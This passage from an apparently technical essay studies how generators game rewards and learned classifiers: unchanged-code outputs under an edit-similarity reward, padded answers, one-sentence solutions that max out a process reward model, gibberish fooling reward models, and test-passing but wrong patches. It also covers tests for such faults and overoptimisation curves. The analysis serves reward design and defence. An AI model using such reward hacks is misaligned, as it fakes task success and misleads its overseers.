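| Equivalent fix, `i < n + 1` | 0.548 | 1.0 | 0.548 |
| No change | 0.924 | 0.6 | 0.554 |

Leaving the function unchanged scores slightly higher than a correct fix, because the unchanged function still builds and passes every test it passed before, which earns 0.6 for execution. On larger tasks, a fully correct edit scores lower than no edit once it is about twice the size of the developer's. Because the formula multiplies characters by lines, an edit with 50% more of each than the developer's is already past that point.

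The risk of failure makes doing nothing even more attractive. An edit the size of the developer's earns a reward of 0.75 if it works. If a failed edit earns nothing, attempting one is worthwhile only when the model succeeds at least about 80% of the time. The model in the experiment, Olmo3 7B, passed all the tests on between 12% and 24% of tasks before training.

The results show some of this effect. After training, 19.94% of the model's outputs left the function unchanged. The researchers had removed tasks in which the original function passed all the new tests, so all of these outputs were failures. They attribute this to the similarity reward, which makes the model more likely to leave the code alone when it cannot carry out the request. The trained model also tended to skip small but necessary changes. When one task required replacing the type `LexError` with `Reject`, the untrained model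 made the change, but the trained model kept the old type.

I would count this as a mild case of observed gaming. The unchanged outputs earn some reward for work the model didn't do, but they don't earn the top score, and nobody intended them to. Many of these tasks were probably too hard for the model anyway, and an unchanged function may cause a programmer less trouble than a broken one. Knowing how often the model left functions unchanged before training would help determine how much the reward contributed.

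Overall, the training worked as intended. On a scale where 0 is the smallest edit that any of seven models made and 1 is the largest, the model's average edit to functions written by Qwen3.5 fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On tasks that it passed both before and after training, the average fell from 0.31 to 0.22, so the drop did not come only from tasks it failed. The share of edits that passed every test fell from 24.1% to 20.3% for functions that Olmo3 7B had written itself, but rose for functions written by each of the other four models, for example from 16.9% to 19.1% for Qwen3.5's.

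One reason the model didn't leave more functions unchanged may be that doing so often failed to earn even the 0.6. Only 19% to 37% of the functions it left unchanged compiled, depending on which model had written them. Presumably the rest of the project had changed and the old functions no longer fitted.

### Documents that match badly and read well

Edit distance can also be wrong when no generator is exploiting it. A few bad comparisons are enough to show that a measure is inaccurate, but detecting gaming requires seeing the generator's behaviour change under optimisation.

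Edit distance can be an inaccurate measure of how well a scanned document has been transcribed. *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) describes a page with a caption that floats beside the main text. A transcription may correctly put the caption before or after the passage, but edit distance heavily penalises whichever position the reference doesn't use. It can also give partial credit for putting the caption in the middle of the passage, which makes the text hard to follow.

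Formulas cause similar trouble. In LaTeX, the notation most mathematicians use, `\frac{a}{b}` and `{a \over b}` are quite different strings that print the same fraction. `x^2` and `x_2` differ by only one character, but the 2 is an exponent in the first and a subscript in the second. Poznanski and colleagues show a real case in which the transcription closer to the reference text prints the wrong formula.

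The olmOCR 2 team replaced edit distance with small tests that a transcription passes or fails. Each test checks one thing, such as whether a sentence appears, a page number is left out, two passages are in the right order, or a formula looks right when printed. The team generated 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages and rewarded the model for the fraction it passed. Its benchmark score rose from 78.5 to 82.4. That gain also reflects new synthetic data and the averaging of six separately trained models, and the benchmark uses the same types of test as the reward.

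*Infinity-Parser* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started from the same base model as olmOCR 2 but kept edit similarity as a reward. It matched each paragraph of the output with a paragraph of the reference, then averaged the similarities of the matched pairs, so a misplaced paragraph no longer spoiled the comparison of everything around it. Two further rewards checked the number of paragraphs and their order. On the benchmark of pass-or-fail tests, the model scored 82.5, about the same as olmOCR 2, whose reward was based on tests. On headers and footers, where the task is mostly to leave text out, olmOCR 2 was clearly ahead, 96.1 to 88.7.

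Their ablation shows how much the extra rewards contributed. The figures are error rates on a different benchmark, OmniDocBench, so lower is better:

| Training | English pages | Chinese pages | Average over nine document types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.220 | 0.265 | 0.183 |
| Imitation | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.159 |
| Edit similarity | 0.169 | 0.224 | 0.156 |
| Edit similarity and paragraph count | 0.159 | 0.200 | 0.112 |
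| Edit similarity, count and order | 0.141 | 0.197 | 0.104 |

Training on edit similarity alone beat imitation, though only narrowly in the last column. Adding the structure checks then cut the error in that column by a further third. This benchmark relies heavily on edit distance, so it favours a model trained on edit distance. The 82.5 on the independent tests is better evidence that the training worked.

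*HunyuanOCR-1.5* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the work, using edit distance for plain text and separate measures for tables and charts. The rows of a chart's data can usually come in any order, and swapping rows with columns leaves the chart the same, so comparing strings would penalise correct answers. Any output that exceeds a length limit or ends in a repeated fragment also scores zero.

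These projects suggest that edit distance is a reasonable reward when there is essentially one right string, as with a paragraph of printed text. It becomes a worse reward as the number of acceptable answers grows, and coding tasks have very many.

### Comparing changes instead of whole files

One way to fix the copying problem is to compare the generator's patch with the developer's patch, as Wei and colleagues did, instead of comparing whole files. The next table shows edit similarity for the faulty loop, calculated both ways. Each patch consists of the old line, `while i < n:`, and the new one, without the surrounding lines that patch files normally include.

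| Output | Whole-function similarity | Patch similarity | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `while i <= n:` | 1.000 | 1.00 | yes |
| `while i < n:` (unchanged) | 0.995 | 0.00 | no |
| `while i > n:` | 0.990 | 0.93 | no |
| `while i < n + 1:` | 0.975 | 0.84 | yes |

The unchanged function drops from nearly full marks to zero, because it has no patch to compare. Comparing patches is worthwhile for this alone, and it takes no extra effort. But it now rewards any edit in the right place. Reversing the comparison sign still scores higher than a correct fix in different words, and a generator that has learned where bugs tend to be could score well by changing the right line wrongly. The reward may also discourage fixes that work but don't resemble the developer's, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

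### Normalising before comparing

Normalising means removing differences that don't matter before measuring the rest. *CreativeBench* standardises spacing and strips comments before it counts four-character sequences. Zhong and colleagues ran both versions through a standard formatter, then removed comments and blank lines, before measuring edits.

This works well against a novelty reward for the tricks it covers. The 200-character comment disappears and the distance goes back to zero. A generator can still rename its variables, or add a line that computes something and never uses it. Mandal, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fitness Functions for Machine Programming*, prevented the last trick in their evolutionary search by detecting and rejecting programs with unused steps. This was easy because their programs were short chains of functions from a list of 41. In a general programming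 language, no procedure can find all the code that has no effect.

Normalising doesn't help with the missing `=`, which is a real difference of only one character. Ordinary prose has little to normalise beyond spacing and punctuation, and doing so would leave "safe" and "unsafe" the same edit distance apart.

### Comparing structure or behaviour

A syntax tree represents a program as nested parts, such as a loop containing a condition and a body. Comparing trees ignores spacing and comments, and if the comparison also ignores variable names, renaming them has no effect. Tree comparison is therefore a good fix for novelty, but it does little for closeness, since the faulty loop differs from the correct one in a single node. In a function with 60 nodes, the similarity is about 0.98.

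Li and colleagues found two faults in the usual tree comparison for tables. Its structure score doesn't show which part of the table is wrong, which makes it hard to learn from. Its content score uses edit distance inside each cell, so it has the same problem that edit distance has with formulas.

Comparing behaviour means running both programs and comparing their outputs. This finally separates the faulty loop from the correct one, as long as some test depends on the loop's last step. It also gives full credit to the rewrite that was 120 edits away.

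However, the results have to be compared exactly. Many early program-writing systems scored candidates by the edit distance between their output and the correct output, and Mandal and colleagues say that this often gives "wildly wrong estimates" of how close a program is to correct. Suppose the right answer is the list 20, 10, 6, 4. A program that does everything correctly except reverse the list at the end returns 4, 6, 10, 20. If each number counts as one symbol, its edit similarity is zero, while a program that prints 20, 10, 6 for every input scores 0.75.

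They instead trained a neural network to estimate, from a record of each step of a program's execution, how close the program was to the unknown correct one. This means a learned classifier guides the search, and programs can exploit its errors. The search still succeeded only when a program reproduced every example exactly, so a program that fooled the network could waste time but could not be returned as the answer.

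### Requiring correctness first

The classifier that favored the buggy function added similarity to fluency, so a high score on either could make up for any other flaw. If similarity counts only after an output passes its tests, the unchanged function gets no credit for being close to the reference.

Several recent novelty rewards use this rule. *ExTra* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, compares each response with earlier ones and rewards novelty only if the answer is correct. In *AR²* (2025), one model rewrites programming problems to make them harder for another. The rewriting model earns a reward for changing a problem from its previous version only if the new problem still requires the same computation. *Forty Shades of Blue* sets a minimum quality score for each prompt and gives no diversity credit to responses below it.

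I think this is the most important repair, because it removes the reward for outputs that are different and wrong, or similar and wrong, whatever the measure of distance. But it only protects what the check covers. The model that padded its arithmetic answers had the right answers, so a check on the final answer alone would have missed the padding. The check has to apply to the whole output, or a separate limit has to cover the rest.

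The product in *CROCODIL* is a softer version of the rule, which is why doing nothing earns 0.6. Most of the execution reward is for not breaking things, and an unchanged function breaks nothing. Rewarding only edits that pass every test would remove the incentive to do nothing, but it would also remove the partial credit that makes a graded reward useful. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same task, so if they all score zero, the model has nothing to learn from.

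This problem is less serious the more often the generator succeeds. Zhong and colleagues sampled eight edits per task. If each had an independent 17% chance of passing every test, 77% of tasks would produce at least one success, and the strict rule would be practical. Real successes cluster on the easier tasks, so the true figure would be lower, and the hardest tasks would contribute nothing. One compromise is to keep the partial credit but give unchanged code a zero, as Wang, Lee and colleagues do. A generator could get round that rule with a single pointless edit, so the rule should be used together with normalising.

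## Testing the classifier before optimising against it

The rewards in the last section were simple enough to check on paper. Most learned classifiers aren't, so anyone who plans to optimise against one should first look for ways to raise its score without improving the output.

Held-out accuracy is a reasonable first filter. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark scores of 113 models and how well they chose among sampled responses on seven other sets of tasks. A higher benchmark score therefore usually means better selection in best-of-n sampling. But *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B, the top model on that benchmark in early 2026, often scores a response higher if it has three spaces between words instead of one.

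The four tests below check for faults like that one. The tests that need the fewest resources come first, and only the last involves optimising a generator.

### Read the weights

If the classifier is a weighted sum, the first step is to multiply each weight by how far the generator could move that feature without improving the output. Suppose the earlier classifier, which scores length, citations and spelling mistakes, gives the average good answer in the training data 4 points more than the average bad one.

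| Feature | Weight | Cheapest way to move it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.5 per 100 words | Pad 400 words to 5,000 | 23 |
| Citations | +0.6 each | Add 20 unread sources | 12 |
| Spelling mistakes | −0.3 each | Correct the usual two | 0.6 |

The classifier fails this test if any gain comes close to the 4-point gap between good and bad answers, because a bad answer could then outscore a good one. It fails on length and citations but passes on spelling, because an answer can't have fewer than zero mistakes, which limits the possible gain.

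Nobody can read the weights of a large neural network this way. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a substitute to use with text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface features, written as yes-or-no rules that a computer can run. Statistical tests then keep the rules that are associated with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another.

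This shows only that the classifier could have learned the feature. To test whether it did, the method uses a language model to remove the feature from examples that have it, while keeping their meaning, and then measures how much the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten features passed the statistical tests. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither classifier relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. On film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 features that were common enough to test. Those features were mostly words that express sentiment, so BERT could presumably still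 recognise it from the rest of the review.

An engineer who looked only at correlations would therefore have worried about many features that the classifier ignores. For a quality classifier, the features to worry about are those it relies on and a generator can easily add.

The method can't find features, such as tone, that no short rule captures. The edits also change other things and often remove several features together, so the measured effect is at best an upper limit on each feature's effect. Ravuru and Srivastava applied only the statistical half of the method to RewardBench 2, where they found strong associations with length, formatting and apologetic refusals. They didn't test a reward model there, so these associations need testing before they can be called faults.

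### Score answers that are bad on purpose

For each of a few dozen prompts, the tester writes an empty answer, a copy of the prompt, a good answer with padding, a good answer with its parts in the wrong places, and an answer that repeats a single good sentence. The classifier fails if any of these scores as high as the generator's honest attempts. The test should include prompts that are hard for the generator, because its honest attempts score poorly there and an empty answer can easily beat them. This test takes minutes, and it would have shown that the *CROCODIL* reward scored an unchanged function higher than a correct fix in different words.

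The best-documented example comes from a model that transcribes document pages. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, describe a reward with 34 terms, which cover table cells, chart values, reading order, bold type and much else. Most of the terms are programs that compare the output with a reference transcription, not learned scores, but a generator can game them in the same ways. The team tested every term on constructed answers before training, and an empty answer earned a quarter of the summed score. They drew three rules from the tests:

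- A term with nothing to compare must return zero. The empty answer had earned its quarter because such terms returned a fixed middle score.
- A check on order must require content. An empty sequence is trivially in order, so an empty page would otherwise do well on reading order.
- A check on counts or labels must require correct placement. Otherwise an answer that has all the right elements, each in the wrong place, still scores well.

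Twelve of the 34 terms are penalties. One applies when an output has more styling than the page does. It exists because the formatting tests measure only recall. They check that text styled on the page is also styled in the transcription, but not that plain text stays plain, so without the penalty, styling every line would raise the score.

Penalties can create new shortcuts. If the only penalty on tables were for leaving one unfinished, a model could avoid it by leaving the table out, so the team also penalises tables with far fewer rows than they should have. For short outputs, they multiply the content scores by a factor that shrinks as the output gets shorter, rather than applying a penalty, which can make an empty page score higher than half a page. For a 3,000-character page, the factor is about 0.97 for half the page and 0.3 for an empty one. An empty page has no content score to multiply,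 so it still gets nothing.

Even so, one training run failed in the opposite direction when the model removed formatting to avoid the formatting penalty. Its formatting score collapsed and its overall score fell. That run had rescaled every term to vary by the same amount, which gave the penalties as much influence as the terms they were supposed to protect. Testing the terms one at a time can't reveal this problem, because a term's influence in this kind of training depends on both its weight and how much it varies among attempts at the same page. Nobody knows that variation until a generator produces attempts.

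Rangapur and colleagues don't compare their model with one trained on an untested reward, and they credit its results mainly to its data. The evidence for the three rules comes from the failures the tests exposed, which are easy to reproduce on paper.

It also helps to check that the bad answers are actually bad. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write patches that would pass a project's tests without fixing the bug. When the model hadn't seen the correct fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the correct fix. Counting those 28 as successful attacks would have meant blaming the tests for accepting good work. These were ordinary software tests, but the same problem applies to learned classifiers.

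### Change the style, then the content

The next test compares how changes in style and content affect the score. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning should barely move the score, while making the content worse in the same style should lower it sharply. A classifier fails if the first change moves the score about as much as the second.

*reWordBench* (2025) reports that leading reward models become substantially less accurate, sometimes worse than chance, after changes that should not affect how two responses rank. The effect of a change can also depend on the kind of prompt. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had language models rewrite responses to add one attribute at a time, then measured how the scores changed. Over a broad mixture of prompts, putting text into lists raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by an average of 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For how-to questions,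 it raised the score by 2.30. The test should therefore cover each kind of prompt separately, because an average over all prompts would have hidden this effect.

Rewriting needs a control, because a language model that rewrites a text tends to tidy it as well. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change whether film reviews began with a vowel, which should not affect their quality. In one review, GPT-4o also corrected many typing errors, and the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to reverse the vowel change, and compared the two rewrites, which both had correct spelling. Both scored −5.6, so the first letter made no difference. This method works as long as the rewriter makes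 much the same incidental changes in both directions.

For the second half, the simplest way to spoil the content is to delete it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) deleted content from 1,000 answers to medical questions, which language models had graded against lists of requirements. One requirement was to ask where the patient lived, and a grader gave credit to an answer that merely noted that guidelines differ between regions. Another model deleted whatever met a given requirement and left the generic statements in place. As a control, it deleted the generic statements and left the required content.

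| Grader | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without the generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Both graders clearly fail. With GPT-4o-mini, an answer that meets the requirement is only 11 percentage points more likely to keep its credit than one that doesn't, which gives a generator little incentive to meet the requirement.

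In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score the individual steps of a piece of reasoning instead of just its final answer. They put two families of these models, Skywork and Qwen, under three levels of pressure. The first level involved no optimisation, only rewritten solutions to maths problems.

Both models did well on style. Rephrasing a solution, or making it wordier or terser, changed the score by less than 0.1 in the great majority of cases. The models were inconsistent on content. When the researchers changed the numbers in a question so that the solution no longer fitted, the average score fell by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. When they removed the question, it fell by only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. They also paired solutions with unrelated questions, but the paper's text and its table of averages conflict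 on which model handled that better, so this report does not use that comparison.

The second level used the classifier's gradients to search for short strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the smallest Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on flawed solutions not used in the search. A larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.39, and Qwen's barely moved. Each average covers only eight solutions, but the gap between 0.92 and the rest is large enough to take seriously. At this point, Qwen looked like the safer choice.

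### Run a short trial and read the winners

At the third level, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on competition problems, with a process reward model's score as its only reward. The reward model was the smallest Skywork model in one run and Qwen in the other.

With Skywork, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The generator had learned to answer every problem with only one sentence, announcing that it would solve the problem step by step.

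Qwen gives a solution the score of its worst step, which explains both results. The researchers suggest that this rule protected Qwen from the search, because raising one step's score tended to lower another's. But a solution with no mathematics has no wrong step, so the same rule gives it full marks. Including an empty or nearly empty answer in the previous test might well have revealed this without any training.

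The trial's conditions were harsh because the generator had 1.5 billion parameters and could rarely solve such problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. A year's competition has 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one problem. The trial shows that both scores can rise without any improvement in reasoning, but it doesn't show how the same classifiers would behave with a generator that often gets the answer right. A trial is more informative on tasks that the generator solves some of the time, because accuracy can then rise or fall. The classifier fails if its score rises while accuracy, or whatever independent measure is available, does not.

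Tiwari and colleagues then tested what the generator had learned from Skywork. They had the generator's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics, and scored them again.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or about 43%, which must have depended on wording.

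The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy had hardly changed and rephrasing leaves some superficial features in place, such as the number of steps and how elaborate they look. The 43% may overstate the effect of wording, because the researchers did not rephrase the solutions from before training, so it includes any drop in score that rephrasing causes in general. That drop is probably small, since rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the score by only 0.02 on average, although that measurement was on a larger Skywork model.

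The contrast between 0.02 and 0.169 is a good reason to repeat the style test on the outputs of the trial run. The test found almost no sensitivity to wording the first time because ordinary solutions don't contain the wording that the generator learned in training. It has a much better chance of finding that sensitivity in the trial run's outputs.

Reviewers should also judge whether the highest-scoring outputs are better than ordinary outputs from the same generator. The two sets should be mixed together and the scores hidden. If reviewers don't prefer the high-scoring outputs, or if those outputs share a trait unrelated to quality, the classifier fails the test.

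Reading the winners a classifier picks is far more efficient than reading a random sample. In the three-output example from the first section, a reviewer who read 50 random outputs could easily miss the bad output C. But when the classifier chooses among 100 draws, it picks C 87% of the time, so a reviewer who reads two such winners has less than a 2% chance of missing it. Best-of-n is a sensible test to run first because it needs no training.

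### How far to trust a pass

Whether a classifier passes depends on how strong an attack the tester uses. Rajan used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack 49 programming tasks, and it found wrong patches that passed the tests for 22.4% of the tasks. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did so for 57.8% of them with the same instructions and unchanged tests. Anyone who reports that a classifier passed should therefore state what produced the bad answers, and a team that plans to optimise a strong generator should not rely on a weak one to find the classifier's faults.

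People cannot think of every bad answer that a classifier should be tested on. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B scored random text very badly but scored some other meaningless text well above reference answers from GPT-5.

A trial also tests the classifier only at the level of optimisation pressure it applies. Suppose C has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.02. Choosing the best of 100 raises expected true quality from 0.75 to 0.85, so the trial looks like a success, but choosing the best of 1,000 lowers it to 0.58. Reading the winners would give some warning. At 100 draws, C accounts for about one in ten of them, so a reviewer who read 30 would have a 95% chance of seeing it. The rarer the fault, the less a trial reveals about a longer run, so the longer run needs its own monitoring.

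If a classifier fails and its designers repair it, the repaired version should go through all four tests again, with new constructed answers and a new trial. Good held-out scores don't show that the repair worked, as the section on removing gamed features explains. The old bad answers are a weak test too, because the designers had them in mind when they made the repair.

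## Deciding how hard to optimise and when to stop

Once a classifier has passed those tests, an engineer has to decide how hard to optimise against it in the real run and how to tell when they have gone too far.

### Measuring pressure

The usual measure is KL divergence from the starting generator. For best-of-n, a simple formula gives it without anyone having to know the generator's probabilities:

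KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

To see why, take an output that scores higher than a fraction *u* of everything the generator produces. It is selected only if the other *n* − 1 draws all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average log of that factor over selected outputs, which is log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*. That average is −1/*n*.

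The argument assumes that the *n* draws never tie or repeat. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. If a generator has two equally likely outputs, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with *n*. In the three-output example from the first section, the divergence at *n* = 100 was 3.10, but the formula gives 3.62. The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. For 100 draws of a long text, where no single version has a probability above one in a million, the error is below 0.02, but it can be large for one-word answers.

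Beirami and colleagues also show that the classifier ranks the highest-scoring of *n* draws above a single ordinary draw at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time.

| n | KL divergence (nats, the unit for natural logarithms) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Going from 16 draws to 100 roughly doubles the divergence and adds five points to the win rate, even if the classifier is perfect.

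For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the exact solution from the first section is, in symbols:

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Here π₀ and π\* are an output's probability before and after optimisation, *r* is its score, and ∝ means "proportional to". If one output scores a point higher than another, optimisation multiplies its odds relative to the other by e^(1/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A high enough score can therefore outweigh a faulty output's initial rarity. At β = 0.1, a faulty output that was a million times rarer than a good one becomes just as likely if it scores 1.4 points higher.

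Soft best-of-n comes close to the same result without training. It draws *n* outputs and picks one at random, weighting each by the same exponential. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the remaining gap, measured as KL divergence, shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

### Where true quality peaks

Measuring true quality at every level of optimisation pressure would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 90,000 of which they used to train classifiers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each classifier and scored the results with the gold model.

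The gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted two curves:

best-of-n: gain = *d*(*a* − *b*·*d*)

reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(*a* − *b*·log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the classifier and the method. Roughly, *a* is how fast quality improves at first and *b* is how fast gaming reduces the improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve is infinitely steep at *d* = 0, so it can't be right at the very start.

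The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, *a* − 2*bd*, is zero. That happens at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), which is a KL divergence of *a*²/(4*b*²) and a gain of *a*²/(4*b*). The same step for reinforcement learning gives *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). The shape around the peak doesn't depend on the constants, so we can work out what it costs to miss:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
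|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the ideal divergence loses less quality than going to double it, so an engineer who is unsure where quality peaks should err on the side of stopping early.

Larger classifiers raised peak quality. In reinforcement learning, they did so by lowering *b*, while *a* hardly changed. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the classifiers did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training four times on the same comparisons had no effect. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

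KL divergence is not comparable between methods. In best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of *n*. In reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and the same improvement required a much larger divergence. A budget of 4 nats from a best-of-n trial is therefore a poor guide to when to stop a training run.

The KL penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. It did raise the classifier score there, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their gold model is also a reward model with the same architecture as the classifiers, and the experiment can't detect the gold model's own errors about what people want.

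### What later measurements change

The same rise and fall in quality appears outside the original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate classifier. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted their results too. A quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact formula deserves less confidence than the general shape.

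Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data, but Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. They trained classifiers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then measured the best gold score each classifier could reach with up to 8,192 draws. The peak gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm itself, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n means about ten times as many draws.

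An engineer can use this rule to scale a budget that already works, but not to set the first one, because the theory includes a constant for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, and nobody knows its value in practice. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm is also weaker than the headline fit suggests. For the smallest classifier, the square root explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm 99.0%, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm did slightly better. Both fit clearly better than any rule in which gains grow with the data or its square root, and under either one the returns to more data are small.

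The same theory gives a quick check on reported gains. If true quality among the starting generator's outputs follows a normal distribution, no method can raise the average by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations. For 100 draws, the limit is 2.7 standard deviations. A larger claimed improvement means that either the measured quality isn't normally distributed or something is wrong with the measure.

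A strong pull towards the starting generator can prevent most of the available gain in quality. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the strength of this pull fiftyfold. Their classifiers were language models that read two stories and named the better one, and their gold model was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. The weakest pull gave the best result, with a peak gold rating of 1,122 on a chess-style scale, compared with 357 for the strongest. Those runs may have ended before quality began to fall.

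They also found that generator size can matter. When the judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, the quality of an 8-billion-parameter generator peaked at around step 130, that of a 4-billion one at around step 320, and those of two smaller ones near the end of the run, at about step 460. A stopping step found with a small generator may therefore be far too late for a large one. Gao and colleagues compared generators at equal divergence rather than equal steps, so this doesn't directly contradict their findings.

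A classifier's held-out accuracy also doesn't show when to stop. In one comparison, a judge saved partway through its own training, at 79.2% accuracy, produced a better generator than the finished judge, at 82.3%.

### Choosing n

Best-of-*n* is easier to tune than training because trying another value of *n* doesn't change the generator. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item. As *n* grows, the selected output is more likely to be one whose score is too high.

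HedgeTune takes a pool of outputs with both classifier scores and trusted scores, and solves for the *n* at which one more draw stops raising the expected trusted score. A direct calculation serves much the same purpose. It ranks each prompt's *N* outputs from the lowest classifier score to the highest. The output at rank *i* has the highest classifier score among *n* draws with probability (*i*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ. Weighting each output's trusted score by that probability and summing gives the expected trusted score for that *n*, and the same pool can be reused for each *n*. The pool should be several times larger than the largest *n* considered, or a handful of outputs will determine the result.

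As *n* grows, true quality can change direction more than once. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one peak or trough, which holds if quality rises and then falls as the classifier score increases, but not in general. Suppose the lowest-scoring 50% of outputs are bad, the next 49% are good, the next 0.99% are bad and the top 0.01% are good. The chance that the highest-scoring of *n* outputs is good rises to 93% at *n* = 6, falls to 5% at around *n* = 460, and passes 90% again at about *n* = 23,000. An engineer should therefore calculate the curve over the whole range of *n* that the compute budget allows, instead of stopping at the first peak or trough.

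The calibration needs trusted scores for thousands of outputs, from people or from an evaluator too resource-intensive for everyday use. It is worth doing only if the same classifier and generator will then be used for many prompts.

Other methods keep *n* large and soften the selection. When Khalaf and colleagues corrupted the top 5% of a classifier's scores, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n once *n* reached about 50. Results on robots are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that the more candidate actions there were to select from, the more selection favoured actions whose scores were too high. With 75 candidates, soft selection helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing the task and avoiding safety violations.

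*Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the right optimisation strength varies by prompt, depending on how the highest scores are distributed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unfamiliar outputs, which it detects by training a second network to predict the classifier's internal features on typical responses. On school arithmetic, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as *n* grew, while the cautious version kept improving.

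### When a KL penalty can't help

The curves so far describe classifiers whose errors grow gradually. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens if a few errors are enormous. It models the score as true quality plus an error. An error is light-tailed if extreme values become rarer at least exponentially, as they do in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they become rarer more slowly.

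With heavy-tailed errors, a generator can raise its average score by any amount, while keeping its KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by very occasionally producing outputs with enormous scores. To add 10 points to the average, it can score above 100 a tenth of the time or above 100,000 once in ten thousand outputs. Our calculation below compares a heavy tail, where the probability of a score above *t* before optimisation is 1/*t*³, with a light one, where it is e^(−*t*).

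| Scores above | Share of outputs | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.00 |

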